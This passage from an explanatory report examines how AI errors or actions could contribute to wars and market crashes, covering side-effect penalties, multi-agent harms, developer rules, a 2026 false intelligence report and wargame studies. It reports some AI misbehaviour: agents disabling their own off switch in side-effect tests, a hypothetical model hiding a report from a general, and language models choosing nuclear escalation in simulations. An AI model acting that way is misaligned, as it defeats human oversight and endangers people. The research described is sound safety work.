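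Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that, in a related civil case, he admitted his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the 2010 flash crash. The false orders made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began. His admission is strong evidence of fraud, but it does not establish that the crash depended on him. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that, according to authorities, his trades "helped start" the crash, while Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) reported only that they "may have contributed".

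Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, applied the but-for test to Sarao. They reconstructed the list of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that he was probably not a but-for cause, and that the large sell order and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash. But they could not see the code of the trading programs active that day, some of which might have reacted to his orders, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders.

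The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. According to the official account, it was the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that a change in delayed price data may have helped bring buyers back, but they call this finding preliminary.

### Trigger, amplifier and underlying weakness

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different parts of the crash. A trigger starts a harmful sequence of events. An amplifier makes the effect larger once the sequence has begun. An underlying weakness exists beforehand and allows a fairly small trigger to do great damage. *Causation Outside the Law* examines a related distinction that Hart and Honoré drew in law between causes and "mere conditions". A court may treat a weakness as a mere condition, but for prevention it can matter more than the trigger.

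The First World War can be divided in the same way. On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too.

| Part | 6 May 2010 | Summer of 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The order to sell 75,000 contracts | The assassination |
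| Amplifier | A program that sold faster as volume rose; high-frequency traders who took the last buy orders | Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia; armies that mobilised in response to one another |
| Underlying weakness | Few buy orders and intermediaries with little room for risk, perhaps made worse by Sarao's false orders | Rival alliances; war plans that depended on moving first |

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 was not enough on its own to cause a war. An anarchist had killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, and no war followed. The 1914 assassination may pass the but-for test for the war that began that summer, but it is less clear that it passes for a European war of some kind within a few years. Historians still disagree about how far some governments wanted a war and used the killing as a pretext. If they did, they might have used another event instead.

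AI could be a trigger, an amplifier or a weakness in a war or crash. The chatbot error that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 could have been a trigger. Agents that sell faster as prices fall would be amplifiers, and a single model used by hundreds of banks would be a weakness even when nothing goes wrong. "AI caused the crash" is therefore vague until someone specifies which part the AI played and what would have happened without it.

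### Are people always the real cause?

Some people would object that software never causes a war or a crash, because people and institutions decide to use it. There is much truth in this. The mutual fund company could have used a broker, entered its orders by hand or chosen a program that took price into account. In 1914, ministers and generals chose to mobilise. Perrow raised the same objection about the 2008 crisis.

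A human decision and a program's rule can both be causes of the same event. If the crash would not have happened without both the company's choice and the program's rule of selling regardless of price, each passes the but-for test. A court may focus on the choice because it can punish a person. Someone trying to prevent the next crash needs to know which causes can be changed and how hard it would be to change them. Regulators could not have removed investors' worries about Greek debt, but a selling program can have a price limit. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares on 10 June 2010, more than three months before the staff published their findings and almost five years before anyone charged Sarao.

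The objection still matters when investigators decide what to change. If a captain has ten seconds to check each warning from a decision-support system, a more accurate model will reduce false alarms, but the captain will still have only ten seconds to catch each one that remains.

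## Why not simply forbid AI systems to cause such harms?

A developer could instruct a language model never to contribute to a war or an economic crash. For most of the history of computing, such an instruction would have been useless because nobody could define "harm" precisely enough to program it. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) pointed out that language models can follow such instructions in ordinary words. The main obstacle now is that a system must be able to tell before it acts which actions would break the rule, and for wars and crashes it usually can't.

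### An outcome that depends on others

A rule against causing a crash is hard to enforce because a crash may come days after the system acts and depends on what other people do. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, for instance, a large sell order was dangerous partly because so few buyers remained. A rule such as "never send an order above $1 million" is easier to enforce, since the system controls the orders it sends and software can check each one.

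Doing nothing can make war more likely, so a system that avoids every action that could lead to war may still help cause one. Suppose a rival state moves troops to the border, and a decision-support system has to recommend either an alert or no response. An alert may seem to confirm the fears of a frightened rival, while no response may suggest to an opportunistic one that an attack would meet little resistance. In 1981, Britain announced that it would withdraw its patrol ship HMS Endurance from the South Atlantic, and many historians think this encouraged Argentina to invade the Falkland Islands the following year.

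The invented figures below show the risk of war in each case.

| Response | If the rival is frightened | If the rival is looking for an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4% | 2% |
| No response | 1% | 6% |

With these figures, not responding is safer if the chance that the rival is an opportunist is below 3/7, or about 43%, and the alert is safer above that. Intelligence about another government's intentions is rarely good enough to tell 35% from 50%. Neither choice brings the risk to zero, so a system that literally followed the rule "never do anything that could lead to war" would have no permitted choice.

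A fund can face the same problem. Suppose it holds $950 million in bonds and $50 million in cash, and its investors ask to withdraw $150 million by tomorrow. To pay them, it has to sell $100 million of bonds, which may push prices down and frighten other investors into withdrawing too. If it refuses to pay, investors in similar funds may fear the same treatment and rush to withdraw. An AI agent running the fund could contribute to a crash either way.

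Even a much narrower ban can be impossible to verify. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, asked whether any method could predict if an agent will ever run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs program A and, if A finishes, runs the dangerous program B. To predict whether B will run, we must know whether A will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means every known method can take impractically long.

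The proof applies only to methods that must work for every agent that can run any program. A developer can still check a simpler agent, such as one whose only tool is an order form with a fixed maximum. This is a good argument for giving agents fewer tools.

### Penalties for side effects

Before language models became common, researchers working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, tried to avoid having to list forbidden outcomes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, warned that an agent rewarded for only one aspect of its environment may disregard everything else. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room gets none for walking around a vase in its path. One remedy is to subtract points whenever the agent changes its surroundings, so that it makes large changes only when the task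 is worth them.

The designer then has to decide how to measure a change. Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting point, so breaking one vase drew the same penalty as breaking a hundred. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed relative reachability, a measure that takes account of the amount of damage. It is the average loss, compared with a baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible situation. Pushing a box into a corner puts more situations out of reach than pushing it along a wall, so it draws a larger penalty.

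The choice of baseline, the state of the world against which an agent's effects are judged, matters as much as the measure of those effects. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it would have been irreversible. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have in that world. Both problems disappeared when the researchers compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

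Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from situations to goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task. An auxiliary value measures how well the agent could achieve one of these goals from its present position, and the agent loses points when an action changes these values. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used this version of the formula:

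adjusted reward = R − (λ / N) × Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(action) − Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, N is the number of auxiliary goals, and Q<sub>i</sub> is the value for goal i after the action or after doing nothing. The symbol Σ means the changes are added up, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily they count.

Suppose a fund's agent would earn a reward of 10 by selling a large block of bonds. It has two auxiliary goals, holding cash and holding bonds. The sale raises the value of the first by 8 and lowers the value of the second by 4, so the absolute changes add up to 12. With λ = 2 and N = 2, the penalty is (2 / 2) × 12 = 12 and the adjusted reward is 10 − 12 = −2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent rejects the sale. If the designer had chosen λ = 1, the penalty would be 6 and the agent would sell, even though the sale would be just as dangerous.

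If the penalty counted only losses, such as the bonds, and not gains, such as the cash, an agent could disable its own off switch without penalty, because staying on makes almost every goal easier to achieve. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, which used doing nothing from the start as the baseline, some agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for every change left it alone.

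The 2020 study tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells, and nobody told it to protect the green ones. On one simple task, it caused 27.8% of the side effects that an ordinary agent did, but on another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. A single auxiliary goal with no particular connection to green cells was enough to protect many of them. But when the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving entirely.

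Doing nothing is also harmless in a game, but it may not be in a border crisis or a run on a fund. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no additional damage compared with a crash, so the formula doesn't penalise the agent for it. Similarly, if doing nothing means that the fund with $150 million of withdrawals fails to pay, the formula treats that failure as normal and may even penalise the agent for preventing it.

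*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its strength after each observed failure. This approach suits frequent small errors better than a one-time event such as a war.

### A thousand small sales

A more serious gap is that limits on each agent's actions don't limit the agents' combined effect. Suppose 1,000 agents manage separate portfolios, and none may sell more than 0.1% of a share's usual daily trading volume. If that volume is $1 billion, each agent may sell $1 million, which would hardly move the price. But if all 1,000 sell on the same morning, they offer $1 billion of shares, a whole day's volume, even though each has kept to its limit.

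A side-effect penalty doesn't close this gap. Each agent compares selling with doing nothing, assuming the others act the same either way. If the other 999 are selling anyway, its sale raises the total only from $999 million to $1 billion. The but-for test fails for the same reason when many sellers bring down a market together.

A tighter limit is not an easy remedy either. Keeping joint sales below 10% of the day's volume would mean limiting each agent to 0.01%, or $100,000. On a day when only ten agents wanted to sell, they could sell just 0.1% between them, which would be needlessly strict. The right limit depends on how many others are selling, which an exchange can see much better than any single agent can.

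An agent could instead ask what would happen if every agent running the same model made the same choice. This would reveal the danger, but the agent would have to know how many copies there were and what assets they held. If all of them then decided not to sell, funds that urgently needed cash would not get it.

The 2020 paper *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* noted that existing work had studied the side effects of single agents, and listed settings with several agents as a topic for further research. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) studied robots that cause harm only in combination. In a warehouse, for instance, several robots carrying large shelves can block a narrow corridor that people need.

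The method uses a central monitor that detects the joint harm and divides the blame among the robots. For each robot, it estimates how much lower the harm could have been if that robot had done something else, such as carrying a smaller shelf. A robot that could have prevented more of the harm receives a larger penalty, and the robots then plan again. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful situations they encountered fell from about 40% to about 10%. A simpler way of assigning blame left it at 39%.

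The result is encouraging, but the monitor had to know in advance which combinations were harmful. The robots were also cooperating, and they revised their plans after being penalized. Competing banks don't share their plans, and nobody has a complete list of the combinations of trades that would cause a crash. Rival armies would presumably refuse a common monitor.

Research on language models raises the same concern. In a test described in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), four agents in a chain considered the same case in each of the 24 possible orders. Even when every agent was aligned, meaning that it behaved as its developer intended, the order could change the outcome and an early mistake could spread down the chain. Franco and Gershenson similarly conclude from theory that agents proven safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. *Agentic Microphysics*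 (2026) therefore recommends designing the rules by which agents interact, as well as training each model. In markets, such rules could limit total selling or require agents to wait before reacting to one another.

### What developers write down

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. One of these, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (current version January 2026), is central to training Claude models. Anthropic prefers "good values and judgment" to strict rules in most situations, but it also sets a few hard constraints that Claude should never break, whatever the instructions or arguments.

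One hard constraint forbids serious help with attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and financial systems. It clearly rules out helping a criminal disable a payment network, but it doesn't stop an agent from selling a client's bonds within its authorised limits, because a sale is not an attack, even if a thousand other agents are selling too. Other hard constraints prohibit helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties and taking part in an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity, but giving bad advice in a border crisis would break neither of them.

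OpenAI puts more emphasis on who may instruct the model. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of an application's developer, and the developer's above the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines but must stay within OpenAI's top-level rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains red-line principles, under which nobody should use its models to "facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as war crimes and weapons of mass destruction. But a war crime is a violation of the laws of war, and a government can start a war without committing one. A mistaken intelligence summary that leads to an invasion is not a war crime either.

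Both companies' absolute rules therefore apply mainly to deliberate misuse. They are much less useful against unintentional errors and correlated behaviour, which the companies leave largely to the model's judgement and other safeguards. The documents also describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. This is one reason researchers test models in simulated crises. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. AI companies set separate limits for military customers.

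### Rules on actions or judgement about consequences

As Anthropic notes, clear rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder for someone to manipulate the model into causing harm. For example, a military system that judged only by consequences might recommend an immediate strike if a forged report indicated that striking would save thousands of lives. A rule against any strike without confirmation from a second source would still apply, however persuasive the forgery.

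Nobody can write a rule for every situation. A rule never to recommend a military alert would be dangerous when a real attack was coming, and a rule always to recommend one could provoke a frightened rival. Anthropic also worries that a model may learn the wrong lesson from narrow rules. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a decision-support system that had to attach a warning to every report might learn to do that instead of checking facts, and officers would soon stop reading the warnings.

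Letting an AI system judge consequences is also risky. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's emphasis on obeying instructions because they feared that a model with long-term goals might evade human control for the greater good. For example, a model whose main goal was to prevent wars might hide a report if it predicted that a general would misuse it. Obedience avoids this problem but offers little protection if the general's order is reckless.

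Anthropic considers rules most useful when mistakes would be very harmful, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when people would have a strong incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to starting a war and, to a lesser extent, to selling in a panic. This supports firm rules for a few actions that software can recognise, such as firing a weapon, exceeding a trading limit or switching off a safeguard. Judgement is more useful for deciding what to recommend within those limits and when to ask a person for help.

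For the fund facing withdrawals, a firm rule could stop the agent from selling any bond at more than 2% below its last price without a manager's approval. Within that rule, the agent could choose which bonds to sell first and warn the manager early if the cash was likely to run out. However, the fund might miss its payment deadline if nobody answered the agent's request in time, and the rule would not constrain the other 999 agents.

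## How could an AI error or action lead to armed conflict?

AI developers' absolute rules would not stop an honest mistake, but such a mistake usually has to pass through several stages before it leads to war. An AI system produces a false statement or takes an action nobody approved, people or other machines act on it, armed forces move, and the rival government responds with force. Somebody can stop the sequence at each stage, and AI is most dangerous where it removes one of these chances to intervene.

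### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

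An analyst at US Special Operations Command wrote the report after asking a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo list. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

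US forces began planning to intercept the ship. Four people described these plans to CNN. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two people said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the chatbot's error. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

It is hard to judge how close this came to war. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reported that CNN did not name its sources and got no response from the Pentagon or the Pacific branch. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. In *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, The Maritime Executive was more cautious, expecting a boarding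 to cause a serious diplomatic incident and describing the error, once caught, as merely a misuse of resources.

Several checks failed. The analyst did not notice that the chatbot's conclusion was false. A commander would normally infer from the standard format that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence, but here software supplied the format and nobody had weighed the evidence properly. Commanders prepared to board a ship belonging to a nuclear-armed state before anyone had traced the claim to its origin. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

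A late human review of the underlying evidence caught the error. Accounts differ on who did the review: Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts". The reviewers had time because a cargo ship is slow, whereas a report of an incoming missile would have left them only minutes.

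Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the remedy is the old practice of checking information against several sources. This is good advice, but a chatbot can make it harder to follow. A reader who saw both public records and signals intelligence behind the claim might have thought two independent sources supported it, even if the link to nuclear weapons came only from the chatbot.

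One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Veteran officials said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to report quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily.

False information can also come from an outdated database. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, citing Bloomberg, describes a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 civilians. Years earlier, an analyst had noted in a digital tool that the former naval site was now a school, but the tool wasn't linked to the main target database. It isn't clear that AI contributed to this error, but a targeting system that relied on the same database could repeat such errors much faster than a person.

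### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the system gave no warning.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission to test whether people trust AI advice too much. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answer. Its advice was random, but participants did not know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

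| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online sample, people whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than chance. But the task was a hard memory test, and participants never learned whether their earlier answers were right, so they had little reason to trust themselves. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, and some participants might have deferred to anyone who disagreed.

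In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The advisers in the study included humans as well as algorithms. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education from the nine-country survey behind *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). After receiving advice, the cadets changed 14% of their answers and the comparison group changed 23%. Both groups were most likely to switch when the advice supposedly came from a well-tested algorithm.

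The result is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason for it. In the practice round, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, close to guessing, so the cadets had better grounds for keeping their first answer. Some of the advice was correct, so rejecting it could also be a mistake.

That mistake has killed people too. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and its strength may depend on the kind of question the machine is answering. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement,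 but one still considered it "useful for intel". People may be less suspicious of a machine on matters of fact, such as the false report about the Chinese ship.

More accurate AI does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation of varying accuracy. Errors may therefore be harder to catch in a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 reports than in one that is wrong once in ten, because few analysts will still be checking the sources by the 900th report.

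### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Errors in automated identification caused deaths before language models existed. Patriot is a US air-defence system that uses radar and software to classify approaching objects, and it can fire automatically or recommend that its crew fire. On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

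A British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The crew also lacked communications equipment that would have shown them more of the surrounding air traffic.

The next day, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that an enemy radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which was actually a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

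In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone eventually. These errors did not widen the war because the victims and the crews were on the same side. If the Tornado had belonged to a nervous neighbouring state, its government would have had to decide whether the shot was deliberate.

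### Less time, and machines that respond to machines

AI can also make war more likely by shortening the time for a decision, even if all its information is correct. A commander who receives a list of targets in minutes rather than days may feel obliged to act in minutes, especially if the enemy has similar software. Using AI for targeting can also leave far fewer people who might question a target. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used the Maven system and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

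The time can shrink further when automated defences respond to one another. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported a warning by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country might then mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

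Suppose two rival states use AI systems that respond to each other's moves within 30 seconds, while a minister needs 20 minutes to assemble advisers. The systems could make 40 moves between them before the meeting began, and the minister would see a long list of hostile acts with no obvious beginning. The 2010 flash crash had a similar feedback loop, but an exchange that all the traders used was able to pause trading, whereas rival states have no shared institution that could pause their systems.

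An AI agent could also start a confrontation on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, notes that an autonomous cyber system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If it entered another country's nuclear command network, that country might be unable to tell an accident from an order. Experts warn that its leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond, and would have to consider whether the intrusion was meant to blind them before a missile strike.

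Governments have misjudged who was behind a cyberattack before. In February 1998, when the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. They had days to do this, and no automated system retaliated against Iraq in the meantime. An attack by an AI agent running on a government's own servers would be harder to explain, because the evidence pointing to that government would be genuine.

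### Forged evidence from a third party

A group that wanted two states to fight could forge evidence of an attack. Rappler's *Video of China 'firing' at US ships cites fake CNN report* examined a 2023 video claiming that Chinese warships had fired warning shots at two American ships. Nothing indicates that AI was involved, and the forgery was poor, since one of the two ships had already left the US Navy for the Egyptian Navy. The video had only about 15,000 views, and the US Navy could have disproved it with a radio call.

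Even a crude forgery can provoke a response from a government minister. In December 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied publicly that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel called the story fictitious, and the matter ended there.

AI makes forgeries cheaper and more convincing, and lets a forger produce many versions that seem to confirm one another. A forged video is most dangerous when it shows something a government cannot quickly check with its own ships, satellites or diplomats. It could also do harm if officials knew it was false but an angry public did not, because leaders might then find it politically difficult to hold back.

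### Do wars start by accident?

Many scholars doubt that errors like these start wars. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that no wars are accidental, although governments often fail to foresee how long and bloody a war will be. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars between states since 1816 in which one state attacked because it expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. The First World War is a disputed example. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders understood what mobilising their armies would lead to and did not lose control of events.

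Serious incidents usually end in diplomacy rather than war, as two between the United States and China did. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps and databases, and three Chinese citizens died. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with a US surveillance plane, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

The false report of 2026 also has a close precedent. In 1993, US intelligence suspected that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia then searched it and found no such ingredients. China protested angrily but did not fight. If US forces had boarded the ship in 2026, war would still have depended on the Chinese government choosing to fight, and the *Yinhe* case suggests that it probably would not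 have.

A deliberate decision can rest on a false belief. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described one way this could happen. A conventional attack on air defences or submarines might also unintentionally threaten the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and deliberately escalate.

The Six-Day War partly supports both sides of this debate. In May 1967, the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai Peninsula, next to Israel. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and found no such troops, yet President Nasser continued, and Israel attacked three weeks later. The false report helped start the crisis, but correcting it did not end the crisis because Nasser by then had other reasons to continue.

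The main reply to the sceptics is that small risks accumulate. If each incident has a probability *p* of leading to war, and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* incidents is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose there are 20 dangerous incidents a year and the chance that each one starts a war, *p*, is 0.1%. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. If AI doubled the number of incidents, the chance would rise to about 63%. If AI halved the number by preventing mistaken identifications, the chance would fall to about 22%.

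These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *p*. A peaceful record doesn't establish it either, because even if *p* were as high as 1%, 300 incidents in a row would end without war about one time in 20. Incidents aren't really independent, though. Governments learn from them, as the US and Soviet governments did when they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and the risk is concentrated in a few tense periods. The false report of 2026 was more dangerous than a routine error because it arrived during a war with Iran, when US commanders had good reason to expect such a cargo.

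### How AI could prevent a war

AI could remove some of the errors that lead to incidents. The *Vincennes* case shows that a machine's identification can be better than a frightened crew's. Software that searches satellite images could also help a government check within hours whether a rival is massing troops. In 1967, this might have helped a leader who was looking for a reason to stop, but Nasser apparently was not looking for one.

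Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about which of them is stronger, since each then expects to gain by fighting. If AI gave both sides more accurate estimates, the weaker one might prefer to negotiate. But accurate estimates are hard to get because, as James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), states have private information about their strength and good reasons to misrepresent it. Each side's AI would also rely partly on its own government's secrets and assumptions, so two systems could make the disagreement worse. Even an accurate estimate might encourage an attack if it showed that one side had a brief advantage.

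AI could slow a decision as well as speed it up. If software reduces six hours of analysis to one, a commander can attack five hours earlier or spend the five hours checking the evidence. Armed forces at war have a strong incentive to attack earlier, so they would probably do the extra checking only if a firm rule required it. They also cannot assume that a language model would recommend patience, because some models have escalated simulated crises.

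Software could also make an intelligence report easier to check by linking each claim to its original document and marking any claim that no document supports. In the case of the Chinese ship, this might have shown the analyst that the nuclear components appeared only in the chatbot's answer. But if the same chatbot did the checking, it might repeat its mistake, so the links would be useful only if someone opened them.

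## Do language models escalate conflicts in experiments?

Language models often escalate in simulated crises, and several have chosen nuclear strikes. How far they escalate varies with the model, the wording of the scenario and the rules of the simulation. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which each player plays a government and chooses moves under fixed rules.

### The first experiments

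In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played all eight countries in each simulation. The simulation covered 14 days and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Each day, the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a language model then summarised the consequences.

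Rivera and co-authors scored each action, from −2 for a step such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. It takes 30 such steps to offset one nuclear attack, so a single extreme choice can dominate an average.

All five models escalated at first. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people rate highly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

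*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and co-authors, added a human comparison by putting models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Few later studies included human players, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the scenario caused the escalation.

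### A nuclear crisis between three models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran his own experiment with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

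Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side with the more escalatory one.

A territorial lead of five points won the game outright. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

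Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Nuclear-level actions could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the escalation was accidental.

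| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in open-ended games | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins in games with deadlines | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Action matched public signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
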